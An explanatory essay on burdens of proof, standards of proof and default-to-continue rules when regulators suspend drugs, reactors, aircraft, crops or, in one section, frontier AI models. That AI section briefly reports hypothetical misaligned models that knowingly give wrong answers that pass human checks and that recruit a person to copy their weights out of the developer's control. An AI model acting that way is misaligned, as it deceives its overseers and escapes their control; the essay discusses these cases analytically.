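# Burden of proof and default-to-continue rules in emergency withdrawal decisions

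## Defaults, burdens and standards of proof

An emergency withdrawal is a decision to take a system out of use, wholly or partly, before anyone has finished investigating a suspected danger. Regulators face such decisions over aircraft, medicines, cars and industrial plants, and companies face them over their own products. Because they must decide before the facts are clear, the outcome depends heavily on rules about who has to prove what, how convincingly, and what happens to the system in the meantime. Usually there is a default-to-continue rule, written or unwritten, that keeps the system running unless someone shows that it is dangerous. A regulator normally has to show this, but the operator, the company that makes or runs the system, holds most of the relevant data.

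In an invented case, a company has sold 40,000 infusion pumps, bedside machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. In March it sends all of them a software update. In May three patients in three hospitals receive several times the dose on their charts. The update may contain a fault, or three nurses may have mistyped a number. The company has the pumps' internal logs and expects to need six weeks to find out which. The regulator has only the three incident reports. The pumps are still running, and switching them off would also hurt people, since many wards have no other way to give these drugs. An impartial expert who read everything available today would put the chance of a dangerous software fault at 60 percent. The comparison that follows keeps that figure fixed and changes only the rules.

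### One body of evidence, four rules

The default is what happens if nobody proves anything in time. If a hearing is six weeks away, the default determines whether hospital pumps are used until then, before anyone has weighed the evidence. They stay in use if the law lets them run until the hearing, but stand idle if the law takes them off the wards as soon as the regulator opens a formal case.

A default can exist without a rule about who must prove what. In the US Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of a boy with learning disabilities had challenged the teaching plan that a school district offered him. The federal statute contained a "stay-put" provision, which keeps a child in the current placement during the dispute. But it did not specify who had to prove the plan good or bad at the hearing, and the case reached the Supreme Court over that question.

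The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a question at all. Little is needed: *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor) reports formulas such as a "scintilla" of evidence, or enough for reasonable minds to disagree. A party that bears this burden and produces nothing loses the point without any weighing. In the pump case, if the regulator must produce evidence on everything, including evidence that the nurses did not mistype, its case fails without being weighed because it has no evidence on mistyping, and the pumps keep running. If instead the company must produce some evidence of mistyping before anyone considers that explanation, the explanation is dropped because the company has not yet read its logs. The company then has no answer to the three overdoses, and the pumps probably stop.

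The party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker, and loses if the matter stays in doubt. This need not be the party with the burden of production. In Prakken and Sartor's example, a person accused of murder who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that there was no self-defence. They also describe a "tactical" burden, which no law assigns. Once the regulator has presented evidence of three overdoses, the company may answer because it expects to lose if it stays silent, but it can withhold its logs if it expects the regulator to fail anyway.

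*Schaffer* is a rare real case in which shifting the burden of persuasion visibly changed the result. After a three-day hearing, an administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district. A federal trial court then held that the district bore the burden. The judge reconsidered, declared the evidence to be in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The US Supreme Court eventually placed the burden on the party seeking relief, on the traditional ground that whoever wants to change the present state of affairs should bear the risk of failing to prove the case. Applied to a running system, that reasoning puts the burden on whoever wants to stop it.

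Prakken and Sartor point out that a fact-finder who is not convinced that a statement is true need not be convinced that it is false. For example, a regulator who cannot prove that a pump is dangerous has not found it safe.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. American civil courts normally require a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that a claim is more likely than not to be true. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a stricter standard, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) concerned only the standard of proof. Sales representatives had sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the law required the employer to prove that they were exempt. The trial court held the company liable because it had not proved this by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court ruled that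 a preponderance was enough and sent the case back, so the lower standard reopened the case even though the burden of proof stayed with the employer. The Court explained that the preponderance standard lets both parties share the risk of error roughly equally. It treats higher standards as exceptions, for cases where a statute or the Constitution requires one or where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as removing citizenship.

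Burden and standard work together, and the pump case shows how. Courts generally attach no number to "clear and convincing"; assume 75 percent here.

| Who must persuade, and of what | Standard | The pumps stop if the chance of a fault is | Result at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator, that the pumps are dangerous | More likely than not | above 50 percent | They stop |
| The regulator, that the pumps are dangerous | Clear and convincing | above 75 percent | They run |
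| The company, that the pumps are safe | More likely than not | 50 percent or more | They stop |
| The company, that the pumps are safe | Clear and convincing | 25 percent or more | They stop |

Each pairing of a burden with a standard of proof sets a single threshold, which may be why *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* calls the line between a burden and a required level of confidence "blurry". If the standard is *s* and the regulator bears the burden, the pumps stop when the chance of danger exceeds *s*. If the company bears the burden, they stop when that chance is at least 1 − *s*. The burden therefore affects the outcome only when the chance of danger is from 1 − *s* to *s*. When *s* is 50 percent, the burden matters only in an exact tie, and the Court in *Schaffer* accordingly expected very few cases to depend on it. When *s* is 75 percent, the burden matters whenever the chance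 of danger is from 25 to 75 percent.

This arithmetic probably understates how much the burden matters in an emergency, because it assumes the decision-maker can estimate a probability. Three weeks into an investigation, the evidence may not support any estimate, and then neither side can meet even the lower standard. According to Black's Law Dictionary, as quoted in the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, the burden of proof determines which side loses if nobody has any evidence or if the answer is "simply too difficult to find".

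### Entering service and leaving it

The company had to satisfy the regulator that its pumps were safe before it could sell them, but now that the pumps are on the wards, the regulator has to show that they are unsafe. Most safety law works this way. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) gives the classic description, separating "screening" agencies, which license new products in advance, from "standard-setting" agencies, which regulate hazards already in the world. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can decline to license a new food additive because the applicant has not proved it safe, without having to show that it is harmful. A standard-setting agency that acted on such grounds would lose in court. In 1980, the Supreme Court held that the US workplace-safety agency had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could tighten the rules on benzene, a carcinogen,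 and that employers did not have to show that their workplaces were safe.

The two procedures also apply different tests. Screening admits only products that are "acceptably safe", while standard-setting excludes only those that are "unacceptably hazardous", and Huber saw "often a wide gap" between the two. A product in that gap can remain on the market if it is already there but would be refused entry if it were new. For example, a new pump with a 60 percent chance of a dangerous fault would have no prospect of a licence, but the same pump may be allowed to stay in use if it is already in service.

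Huber distinguished new kinds of hazard from old ones, and he complained that premarket approval was too strict because it kept out new products that might be safer than the old ones. His account of who pays also applies well to the life of a single product, though. Before approval, the applicant pays for the tests, and a maker who expects to earn $19 million from a pesticide will not spend $20 million on testing it, however safe it is. The applicant also loses sales for every month of delay. Once the product is in use, the agency pays to find out what is wrong, and delay postpones the operator's costs. The pump company therefore has much less reason to hurry its evidence now than it had before it got the licence.

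The contrast depends on the licensing rules, which can make a licence expire. According to *What is FDA's authority to revoke an approval*, a guide by the consultancy Prometrika, a US drug approval continues until the company asks to end it or the FDA starts a withdrawal process, whereas a European approval lasts five years and the company must then renew it, with yearly reassessment for conditional approvals. In Europe, the product therefore faces review again, and permission lapses if nobody acts.

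### Kinds of stop

"Taking the pumps out of service" could mean at least five different things. One is a suspension, which temporarily stops their use but leaves the licence in place. Who bears the burden of persuasion during a suspension depends on how it ends. If it lapses after thirty days unless the regulator renews it, the regulator must make its case again each month. If it lasts until the company demonstrates a repair, the company bears the burden, regardless of who bore it when the suspension began.

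A recall applies to pumps that customers already have. They go back to the factory, or a technician repairs them on the ward. A ban on new sales would leave all 40,000 in use. Revocation ends the permission to sell, and a company that wants to return to the market must apply again and prove safety before approval, as a new applicant would.

The company could also undo the March update and return the pumps to the earlier version. This is cheap and quick and keeps the wards supplied, but it helps only if the update introduced the fault, and it brings back any defects the update repaired. Finally, the regulator could limit some uses, such as by barring the pumps from children's wards or from use with drugs that can kill in overdose. The 2001 edition of the FDA's rules for certain medicines similarly allows a medicine to be restricted to particular facilities, specially trained physicians, or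 patients who undergo specified procedures. These limits must be proportionate to the specific safety concern.

### Frontier AI models, misalignment and misuse

An AI model is a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as making predictions or generating text. Most models today learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a "system" as a model that a developer has combined with other components, such as a chat interface or content filters. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Deploying it means making it available to users in real-world settings. The developer is its operator in the sense used above.

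The effect of a stop depends on whether it applies to a model or to a system built on it. Many companies can build products on one model, so withdrawing one product leaves the model running in the others, while withdrawing the model halts them all. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can cut off access or restore an earlier version remotely. But if the model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

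*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of ways to restrict or withdraw a model when its developer controls access to it. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove capabilities or features, prohibit certain applications, or shut the model down and even destroy it. The paper describes such restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for openly released models. In one of its hypothetical incidents, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and journalists then discover that someone is using agents built on the model to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for several months, exempting only safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

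That incident is a case of misuse, because people directed the model towards harm. An AI model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend. Some published definitions of misalignment are broader than others. Bengio and colleagues count any propensity of an AI to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, requires that the system "knowingly" cause harm against the developer's intent, though it applies "knowingly" even to an instinctive bias that training has left behind.

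Shah and colleagues sort the cases by who, if anyone, has bad intent. A hacker who gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure is misusing it. A model is misaligned if it gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. They add a category for mistakes, such as when a model running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. A mistake and a misaligned act can look identical from outside, since nobody asked for the harm in either case, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the model knew.

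Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even a perfectly aligned and very capable system would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because it would serve whoever directed it. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk.

For an emergency withdrawal, the distinction between misuse and misalignment affects both the evidence and the remedy. An investigator of misuse can look for a culprit and a record of what that person asked the model to do, and blocking the account may be enough. Misalignment is a fault in the model, which is the same for every user, so blocking accounts does not fix it. A developer under suspicion therefore has a reason to blame its users, much as the pump company has a reason to blame the nurses. Sometimes the users will be at fault, and sometimes both a user and the model will be.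 Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the developer's control. Banning that person would leave the misaligned model running.

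## What the law requires before something in service is stopped

An American regulator that wants to stop a licensed activity normally works under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The section *Hearings; presiding employees; powers and duties; burden of proof; evidence* says that "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless another statute provides otherwise. An agency that seeks a shutdown order is its proponent, so the agency has to make the case. In hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* places the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise.

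### Ties, standards and warnings

For decades agencies could argue that "burden of proof" in the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act meant only a burden of production. The US Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko, who had mined coal for 31 years, claimed benefits for black lung disease. The judge found the evidence equally strong on both sides and ruled for Ondecko under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, which decided ties in the claimant's favor. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because lawyers in 1946 understood "burden of proof" to mean the burden of persuasion. Whoever asks for an order must therefore lose when the evidence is even.

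The Court also objected that the Department's reading would let each agency choose who bears the risk of doubt. A safety agency that wants operators to bear that risk therefore generally needs a statute, such as the one Congress passed for pesticides. The Court did not decide whether a clearly written regulation could ever be enough.

The standard of proof in these hearings is a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, as Justice Brennan explained in *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981). The Commission had found that a mutual fund manager committed fraud and had permanently barred him from working with investment advisers. He argued that so severe a penalty required clear and convincing evidence. Brennan replied that Congress had already chosen the preponderance standard in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and that it was not the Court's role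 to judge whether that choice was wise.

Under these rules the regulator in the pump case would win, but only after a hearing. An operator's main protection is the time the procedure takes, since a 50 percent threshold is not hard to reach with good evidence. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*, a trade analysis, reports that the FDA took 207 days to review Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, and about two and a half years to withdraw its approval. That dispute was about whether the drug worked, so nobody treated it as an emergency.

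Under section 558 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an agency must also warn a licence holder before it begins proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. It must tell the holder in writing what the problem is and give the holder a chance to show compliance or achieve it. The exceptions are wilful violations and cases where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The NRC's own regulations use nearly the same wording, with the same exceptions. When the safety exception applies, the agency can skip the warning, but as the proponent of the order it still has to prove its case.

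Section 558 also contains a written default-to-continue rule. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays in force until the agency reaches a final decision, so the activity can continue even if the agency delays.

### Stopping first and holding the hearing afterwards

The Constitution also bars the government from taking property without due process of law. A licence counts as property if the state can suspend it only for a proven reason. The holder of such a licence must have a fair chance to be heard. In an emergency, the dispute is usually about whether that chance must come before the suspension.

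Courts decide what the law requires by using a balancing test that Justice Powell set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had ended Eldridge's disability benefits without a prior hearing after a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. Powell weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure (and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it), and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

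Eldridge lost, even though a hearing and decision would have taken more than a year. He would receive full back payment if he eventually won, and a hearing would add little because the decision depended mostly on written reports by medical specialists. Powell contrasted this with welfare recipients, who are entitled to a hearing before their payments stop because they may have nothing to live on while they wait.

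Courts do not put numbers on the test, but writing it as a comparison makes it easier to apply to a dangerous product. Suppose a prior hearing would lower the chance of a wrongful stop by *d*, a wrongful stop would cost the operator *V*, and waiting for the hearing would cost the government and the public *C*. The operator is due a prior hearing, roughly, when *d* × *V* is greater than *C*. If a hearing would cut the chance of wrongly stopping the pumps from 40 percent to 10 percent, and a wrongful stop would cost the company $20 million, the hearing is worth $6 million to the company. The regulator may stop the pumps first if six more weeks of use would do more than $6 million in expected harm.

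In this comparison, the loss to patients who depend on the pumps counts only if the government includes it in its own view of the public interest, because it is not a loss of the company's property.

The leading case on suspending a licence before a hearing arose from a harness race in New York in June 1976. A horse called Be Alert finished second, and a routine urine test afterwards showed a drug. The trainer, John Barchi, denied any knowledge of it and passed two lie-detector tests. The state racing board still suspended his licence for 15 days without a formal hearing. It relied on a rule that presumed the trainer had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it, unless he produced evidence to the contrary.

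In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a horse trainer before a hearing if it had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that the trainer had at least been negligent. The word of the state's testing official was enough at that stage, even though it was still unchallenged and might be wrong. But the Court found the suspension unconstitutional because New York law did not ensure a prompt hearing afterwards. The law set no deadline for the hearing and gave the board another 30 days after it to decide, so a trainer could easily serve the full 15-day suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court saw little public interest in delaying the hearing.

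The case for acting before a hearing is stronger when safety is at stake than when the integrity of racing is. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), Illinois had revoked a driver's licence without a prior hearing after repeated traffic convictions. The US Supreme Court accepted this partly because it removed hazardous drivers from the road promptly. The convictions also left little to dispute, since the driver wanted a hearing only to ask for leniency. Acting first is harder to justify for a suspected fault in a complicated product, because the facts a hearing would examine are still in doubt.

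### "Imminent hazard" and the withdrawal of phenformin

In 1962, Congress amended the federal drug statute, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), to add an emergency power for medicines. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary may suspend a drug's approval immediately and must then offer the maker an expedited hearing. The Secretary cannot delegate this decision, even to the head of the FDA. Under federal regulations (eCFR), generic copies also lose their approval while the original drug is suspended.

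Joseph Califano, the Secretary at the time, used the power in 1977 against phenformin, a pill that lowered blood sugar in people with adult-onset diabetes. It could also cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. An FDA advisory committee had unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market in October 1976. In April 1977 a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned for an emergency suspension. The FDA opened ordinary withdrawal proceedings on May 6 and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. Califano issued the suspension order on July 25.

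The order relied on an estimate of how many people might die before the ordinary procedure was finished. The FDA calculated that there were 0.25 to 4 cases of lactic acidosis a year for every 1,000 users and that about half were fatal, which meant 4 to 60 deaths a month. Finishing the ordinary procedure could take another six to twelve months, during which 10 to 700 people might die.

Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug available, but in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) Judge Corcoran refused to block the order. The plaintiffs argued that an imminent hazard meant a sudden crisis, and that much of the data had been available for a long time. Corcoran rejected this reading and used a test from earlier pesticide cases, which required a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced" before the ordinary procedure could realistically finish. Old data could support an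 emergency if officials had only recently worked out how large the risk was.

Corcoran also accepted the criteria that Califano had used:

- how severe the harm could be while the ordinary procedure ran its course;
- how likely that harm was;
- what patients would risk if the drug disappeared at once, given the other treatments available;
- how likely the drug was to be withdrawn in the end;
- whether some other measure could protect the public.

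These criteria make the emergency decision partly a forecast of the ordinary one. They also include the harm of stopping, which the phrase "imminent hazard" does not mention. Califano therefore gave patients 90 days to change treatment and planned a limited supply for the few whose need for the drug outweighed its risk. Corcoran found both arrangements reasonable. But by the FDA's own estimate, 90 more days of unchanged use would have led to about 12 to 180 more deaths, and general marketing was not due to end until October 23, more than two weeks after the ordinary hearings were scheduled to begin.

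In court, the doctors and patients challenging the phenformin suspension had to show a substantial likelihood that they could prove Califano's decision arbitrary, and respectable scientific opinion on both sides was not enough for that. Califano did not have to persuade the judge that the drug was too dangerous. The estimate of deaths supported the suspension despite its sixteen-fold range. Once a regulator has used an emergency power, doubt tends to favour keeping the product off the market.

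Phenformin appears to be the only drug that a Secretary has suspended as an imminent hazard, and it became a benchmark for declining to suspend others. Pink Sheet's trade report *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* describes how Margaret Heckler, Secretary from 1983 to 1985, declined to find that two anti-inflammatory drugs were an imminent hazard and asked for label changes instead. The FDA's best estimate for these drugs was 16 deaths per million users, which Heckler compared with 60 to 1,000 per million for phenformin.

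FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026) says that, apart from the Secretary's suspension power, there are no "interim orders" the agency can issue. Government lawyers were responding to a judge in Louisiana's lawsuit over the rules for dispensing the abortion drug mifepristone, who had asked whether the FDA could act immediately if it found a safety problem during its own review. The agency can order a new warning on the label, but if the company resists, the process can take about three months: the company has 30 days to reply, up to 30 days of discussions follow, the FDA has 15 days to issue the order, and the company has another 15 to file the change. To change the conditions under which doctors and pharmacies supply a drug, the FDA can give the maker 120 days to propose changes and then take up to 180 days to decide, although it may move faster.

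The final ground for withdrawal is easier for the FDA to meet than the general rule might suggest. New evidence, read together with the old, must show that the drug "is not shown to be safe". The FDA therefore needs evidence that undermines the earlier finding of safety, but it does not have to show that the drug is dangerous.

The FDA often asks a company to withdraw a product voluntarily instead of using formal procedures. In April 2020, it asked every maker of ranitidine, a heartburn medicine, to do so. The rarity of formal suspensions is therefore weak evidence that officials tolerate dangerous drugs. Companies may agree because they know the FDA has the power to suspend a product, but a request does not protect the public if a company refuses.

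### Reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was wilful. Under 10 CFR 2.202, the licensee can demand a hearing and ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect. The licensee must offer evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff must then persuade the officer that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The order stays in force during this process.

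Adequate evidence is close to the probable cause standard in *Barry v. Barchi*. It requires reasonably trustworthy facts that would lead a cautious person to believe that the charges are true and the order is necessary. This standard is lower than a preponderance of the evidence and applies only to the interim period. If the licensee contests the order itself, the staff must prove the case at the full hearing.

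The NRC has repeatedly used immediately effective orders to impose new requirements, such as security measures after the September 2001 attacks, but it has rarely used them to shut down a power reactor. In the best-known case, it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. In 2001 it drafted a shutdown order for the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio but did not issue it.

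Reactors do stop for safety reasons without such orders. In a letter to congressional auditors, the NRC (2004) said that each plant's technical specifications, which form part of its licence, list conditions that require it to shut down. One is a leak from the boundary that holds the reactor's pressurised cooling water. The operator agreed to these conditions before the plant ran, so when one occurs, nobody has to prove that continued operation is dangerous. The approach works for faults that someone foresaw and that the operator detects and reports.

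When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends or revokes a certificate, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency. By default, the appeal puts the order on hold, so a pilot or an airline can keep flying until the Board decides. If the FAA declares that an emergency exists and safety requires immediate effect, the order applies during the appeal.

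The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review the emergency finding, and the Board must answer within five days. The Board has 60 days to decide the whole appeal, in which the FAA must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. Under these deadlines, the holder gets the prompt hearing that Barchi did not. A wrongly grounded pilot can still lose up to two months of work, but the Board can end the emergency part of the order within a week.

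The FAA regularly uses emergency orders against individual pilots and companies. It stops a whole type of aircraft much less often, and has used several legal instruments to do so. It suspended the DC-10's design certificate in 1979, grounded the Boeing 787 through an emergency airworthiness directive in 2013, and prohibited flights of the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in 2019. The statute behind the 2019 order allows the FAA to act "with or without notice" when it decides that an emergency requires immediate action, but sets no numerical or verbal standard of proof for that decision.

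### An authorised crop in the European Union

For one class of authorised products, the European Union's emergency standard is stricter than the American ones, although the EU is often thought of as more precautionary. In April 2013 Italy asked the European Commission for emergency measures against MON 810, an EU-authorised maize that Monsanto had genetically modified to resist insects. Italy cited new studies by two Italian research institutes, but the Commission did not see an urgent case for the measures. Italy banned cultivation by decree in July, and in September the European Food Safety Authority reported finding no new scientific evidence to support emergency measures.

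Giorgio Fidenato and other farmers planted genetically modified maize despite an Italian ban, and prosecutors charged them. A court in Udine asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Italy could justify the ban by the precautionary principle, which allows provisional protective measures under European food law while scientific uncertainty persists. In *Fidenato* (case C-111/16, 2017), the Court ruled that it could not. The regulation on genetically modified food and feed permits emergency measures only where it is "evident" that an authorised product is likely to pose a serious risk to health or the environment. Uncertainty alone does not meet that test, and new and reliable scientific data must support the suspected risk.

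The Court's main reason was that such products have already passed a full scientific assessment. Without a stricter test, any member state could reopen that assessment by citing doubts the assessors had already considered. This reasoning is persuasive when the assessment examined the suspected danger, but much weaker when the suspicion concerns something the assessors never tested, because the authorisation then provides little evidence about it. The infusion pumps are an example, since they were licensed before the March update.

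Italy could still prohibit cultivation of the maize after *Fidenato*. A 2015 directive allows member states to exclude authorised crops from their territory on grounds such as land use or agricultural policy, and Italy has done so. A government can therefore stop cultivation more easily for reasons unrelated to danger than by alleging a danger it cannot yet demonstrate.

### How the emergency rules compare

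| Regime | Who bears the burden | Standard | Can the stop precede a hearing? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General US licensing rule | The agency | More likely than not | Usually no | Routine |
| US drugs | The Secretary must find a hazard; challengers must then show that the finding was arbitrary | Imminent hazard: substantial likelihood of serious harm before the ordinary procedure ends | Yes | Apparently once, in 1977 |
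| US nuclear plants | NRC staff, after the licensee produces evidence against immediate effect | Adequate evidence, similar to probable cause | Yes | Repeatedly for new requirements; rarely to shut a power reactor |
| US aviation certificates | The FAA | Emergency in which safety requires immediate effect; more likely than not at the later hearing | Yes | Regularly against pilots and companies; rarely against an aircraft type |
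| EU authorised genetically modified crops | The Commission or member state that wants the measure | Evident that the product is likely to pose a serious risk | Yes, if the standard is met | Italy and France tried it against MON 810; the Commission did not |

The American emergency rules make it easier to stop something in service by postponing the hearing, and the nuclear rule also explicitly lowers the standard of proof for the interim period. The European rule for authorised crops allows quick action but requires clearer evidence. Under all of these rules, a public authority has to act first. If the Secretary, the NRC or the FAA does nothing, the drug stays on sale, the reactor keeps running and the aircraft keeps flying, unless the operator stops voluntarily or a condition in the licence applies.

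A lower standard of proof helps only a regulator that has the evidence to meet it. New York's racing board could suspend Barchi within weeks because its rules required a drug test of every horse that finished in the top three. The NRC says it "must rely heavily" on the companies it regulates for complete and accurate information about their plants.

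## Why continuing is usually the default

If a regulator does nothing, a suspected system keeps running. This suits the company that runs it, but there is also a serious argument for it, with five premises:

1. The system passed an approval process and has worked since, which is evidence that it is safe.
2. Stopping it has certain and immediate costs, while the suspected harm may never happen.
3. People depend on it, and whatever they would use instead may be worse.
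4. A high bar protects companies from arbitrary or political orders.
5. If better evidence of danger appears, the regulator can still stop the system then.

The last premise supports all the others. A good record, the losses a stop would cause, the needs of users and the fear of abuse are reasons to tolerate some risk for a while, and tolerating it is much easier to defend if someone can end the risk in time.

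### Approval and a good record

Everyday use also tests a product. If the infusion pumps have given correct doses for years, three incident reports should not alarm a regulator much, because with 40,000 pumps in use some nurses will mistype a number. The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on similar reasoning when it protected authorised maize from national bans.

The objection is that a record is evidence only about dangers it would have revealed. The Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine can in rare cases cause dangerous blood clots with a shortage of platelets. An FDA memorandum, *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022), gives a rate of about 3.8 reported cases per million doses up to August 2021. The main trial before authorisation gave the vaccine to 21,895 people, so at that rate, the expected number of cases was 0.08. One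 case did occur, but the FDA could not tell from the trial whether the vaccine had caused it.

A short record of success is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A NASA manager told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that, the night before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, he had defended the existing launch rules partly because the shuttle had flown successfully under them 24 times. Even if every flight had carried a 12 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been about one in twenty.

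A defender of the default can reply that weak evidence is better than none, and that evidence accumulates as more people use the product. Six reported cases after 6.8 million doses of the vaccine showed that the clots were not common, though nobody yet knew how rare they were.

But this reply works only while the system and its use stay the same. The pumps' good record dates from before the March software update, so the regulator should count only the two months since then. A change in use can also make a past record less relevant. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had never flown with the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets, colder than 53°F. Forecasters expected about 26°F on the morning of the launch, and the 24 earlier flights were poor evidence about launching in such cold.

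### The costs of stopping

If the regulator switches off the pumps, some wards will be unable to give certain drugs tomorrow, whereas the software fault may not exist. It seems reasonable to avoid the harm that is sure to happen.

However, the certain harm from stopping can be much smaller than the uncertain harm from continuing. Suppose that six weeks without the pumps would lead to four deaths, and that six weeks with them would lead to 20 deaths if the software is faulty and none if it is not. If the chance of a fault is 60 percent, continuing would lead to 12 deaths on average, three times as many as stopping. A defender of the default can answer that the estimate for stopping is more reliable. Hospitals know how many patients need the pumps, but the 60 percent is a judgement from three incident reports, and an official who acts on such judgements will stop many safe products. That is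 a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but not to treat the chance of a fault as zero.

The argument from dependence faces a similar objection, because it weakens as the alternatives improve. A regulator can also make a withdrawal less abrupt, as Califano did when he gave phenformin patients 90 days to change treatment. But the people with the fewest alternatives often rely most on the suspected product, and an average over all users hides what happens to them.

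### The Johnson & Johnson pause

In April 2021, American officials paused a widely used vaccine on little evidence, and researchers then tried to measure the consequences. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) recommended the pause on April 13 "out of an abundance of caution". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA had six reports of blood clots, all in women aged 18 to 48, from more than 6.8 million doses. The agencies also wanted time to alert doctors that heparin, the usual treatment, could be dangerous for these patients.

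The pause lasted ten days. By April 21, doctors at the two agencies had confirmed 15 cases among about 7.98 million doses, and three of the patients had died, according to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021). On April 23 the committee, which advises the CDC on vaccines, voted 10 to 4 to resume use in all adults, and the FDA added a warning. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about the risk to women under 50.

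The reported rate doubled in nine days, from 0.9 to 1.9 cases per million doses, and doubled again by the end of August. Officials would have had to wait months for a stable figure.

The pause itself probably prevented very little harm from clots. At the average pace of the previous six weeks, about 1.6 million people would have received the vaccine in those ten days. At the rates the FDA later reported, about six of them would have developed the clots and one would have died. Some of these people had the same injection later, so the pause prevented even less harm than these figures suggest. The warning to doctors may have helped some patients, but Farizo and colleagues report that the share of cases that were fatal did not fall after the pause, and that none of the patients who died had received intravenous heparin.

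The CDC estimated from models that resuming vaccination at half the earlier pace would prevent 586 to 1,435 Covid deaths over six months and cause 26 clotting cases. Critics could cite the much larger number of deaths, but that estimate compares resuming with never resuming. A ten-day pause leads to deaths only if people catch Covid while they wait, or if it puts them off vaccination altogether.

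Kohler's Stanford honours thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (2022), estimates from a model that 11 million more Americans would have had a vaccine by mid-June without the 2021 pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The shortfall could have caused as many as 500 additional Covid deaths in nine weeks. It was similar for every manufacturer, which Kohler takes as a sign that distrust spread to the other vaccines. But vaccination would also have slowed for every manufacturer if the country was running out of willing people, which is how the COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* (2021) explains the slowdown. Its surveys found no evidence that the pause changed anyone's intention to get vaccinated.

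Other researchers also found little effect on overall willingness:

- Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, used a Census Bureau survey and found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy among adults. People who were already hesitant did become more worried about safety.
- Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed unvaccinated Americans. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, by 0.4 points during it, and not at all afterwards. Among Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents, however, hesitancy had been falling and rose during the pause before levelling off.
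- Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 European countries that paused a similar vaccine in March 2021 with nine that did not. First-dose uptake was about half a percent lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be chance.

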